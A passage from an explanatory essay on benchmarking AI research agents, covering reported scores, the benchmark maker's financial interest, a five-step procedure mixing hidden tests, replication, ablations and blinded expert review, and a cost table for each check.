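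Claude Fable 5.2 did best of five models, with a normalized average of 0.523, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the five reached the company's threshold for high performance on any of the 25 problems. How bad that is depends on how high that threshold is, and a comparison with experts under the same conditions, as in RE-Bench, would make it much easier to judge.

Synthetic Sciences also has a financial interest in the subject. It sells AI research agents (YesPress, *Synthetic Sciences*, 2026), and the benchmark runs in its own virtual laboratory. It has released 15 of the problems with full records of the agents' work, so other researchers can check whether a low score came from a bad method or a bad homemade metric. Those 15 will be less useful for testing future models, which may have trained on them.

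### Combining the methods

A hidden test can't assess the question, and a reviewer can't tell from a manuscript whether an improvement is real. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) combines the two by having agents submit a paper together with numerical results that a program can check. Physicists built its tasks from their own research. For a benchmark of training methods, a designer could extend this into a procedure:

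1. Before the run, fix the hidden test, and have experts write down the conditions that a convincing answer must meet.
2. Collect the agent's code, logs and paper. An auditing agent compares every claim with the logs, and a person confirms whatever it flags.
3. Retrain promising submissions on new seeds.
4. Classify the changes, then remove them one at a time to see which ones matter.
5. Give the best work to experts along with some human attempts, without revealing which is which.

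Hiding authorship from the experts answers the objection about bias in shadow evaluations, though the experts may still recognize agents' prose. To make this less likely, a designer can first have all the papers rewritten in one plain style, as long as somebody checks that the rewriting didn't change any claims.

The checks differ greatly in cost. The estimates below use the rates in Jaffe and Sherburn ($2.50 per GPU-hour and $119 per hour of expert time) and assume a final training run of 12 hours on one GPU. The reading times are also assumptions.

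| Check | Work for one submission | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test | One training run | $30 |
| Replication | Three runs on new seeds | $90 |
| Classifying the changes | Two people, one hour each | $238 |
| Removing each of three changes | Nine runs | $270 |
| Expert reading of paper, code and logs | One person, two days | $1,904 |

Having experts read all 100 submissions would cost about $190,000. Suppose that 20 submissions clearly beat the baseline on the hidden test and 12 of those hold up on new seeds. The designer classifies the changes in these 12 and tests the changes by removing them. Experts then read only the six most interesting submissions, plus four that the designer draws at random from the other 94. This process costs about $30,000, nearly two-thirds of it for the experts. Producing the 100 submissions would cost about $28,000 at $282 per run, so judging them this way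 roughly doubles the total cost.

The four random submissions matter because every earlier step selects for a high score. A promising loss function with a badly chosen learning rate would fail the hidden test, as would a careful negative result. If the experts find valuable work among these four, the designer should read more of the rejected submissions before concluding that the agents had no good ideas.
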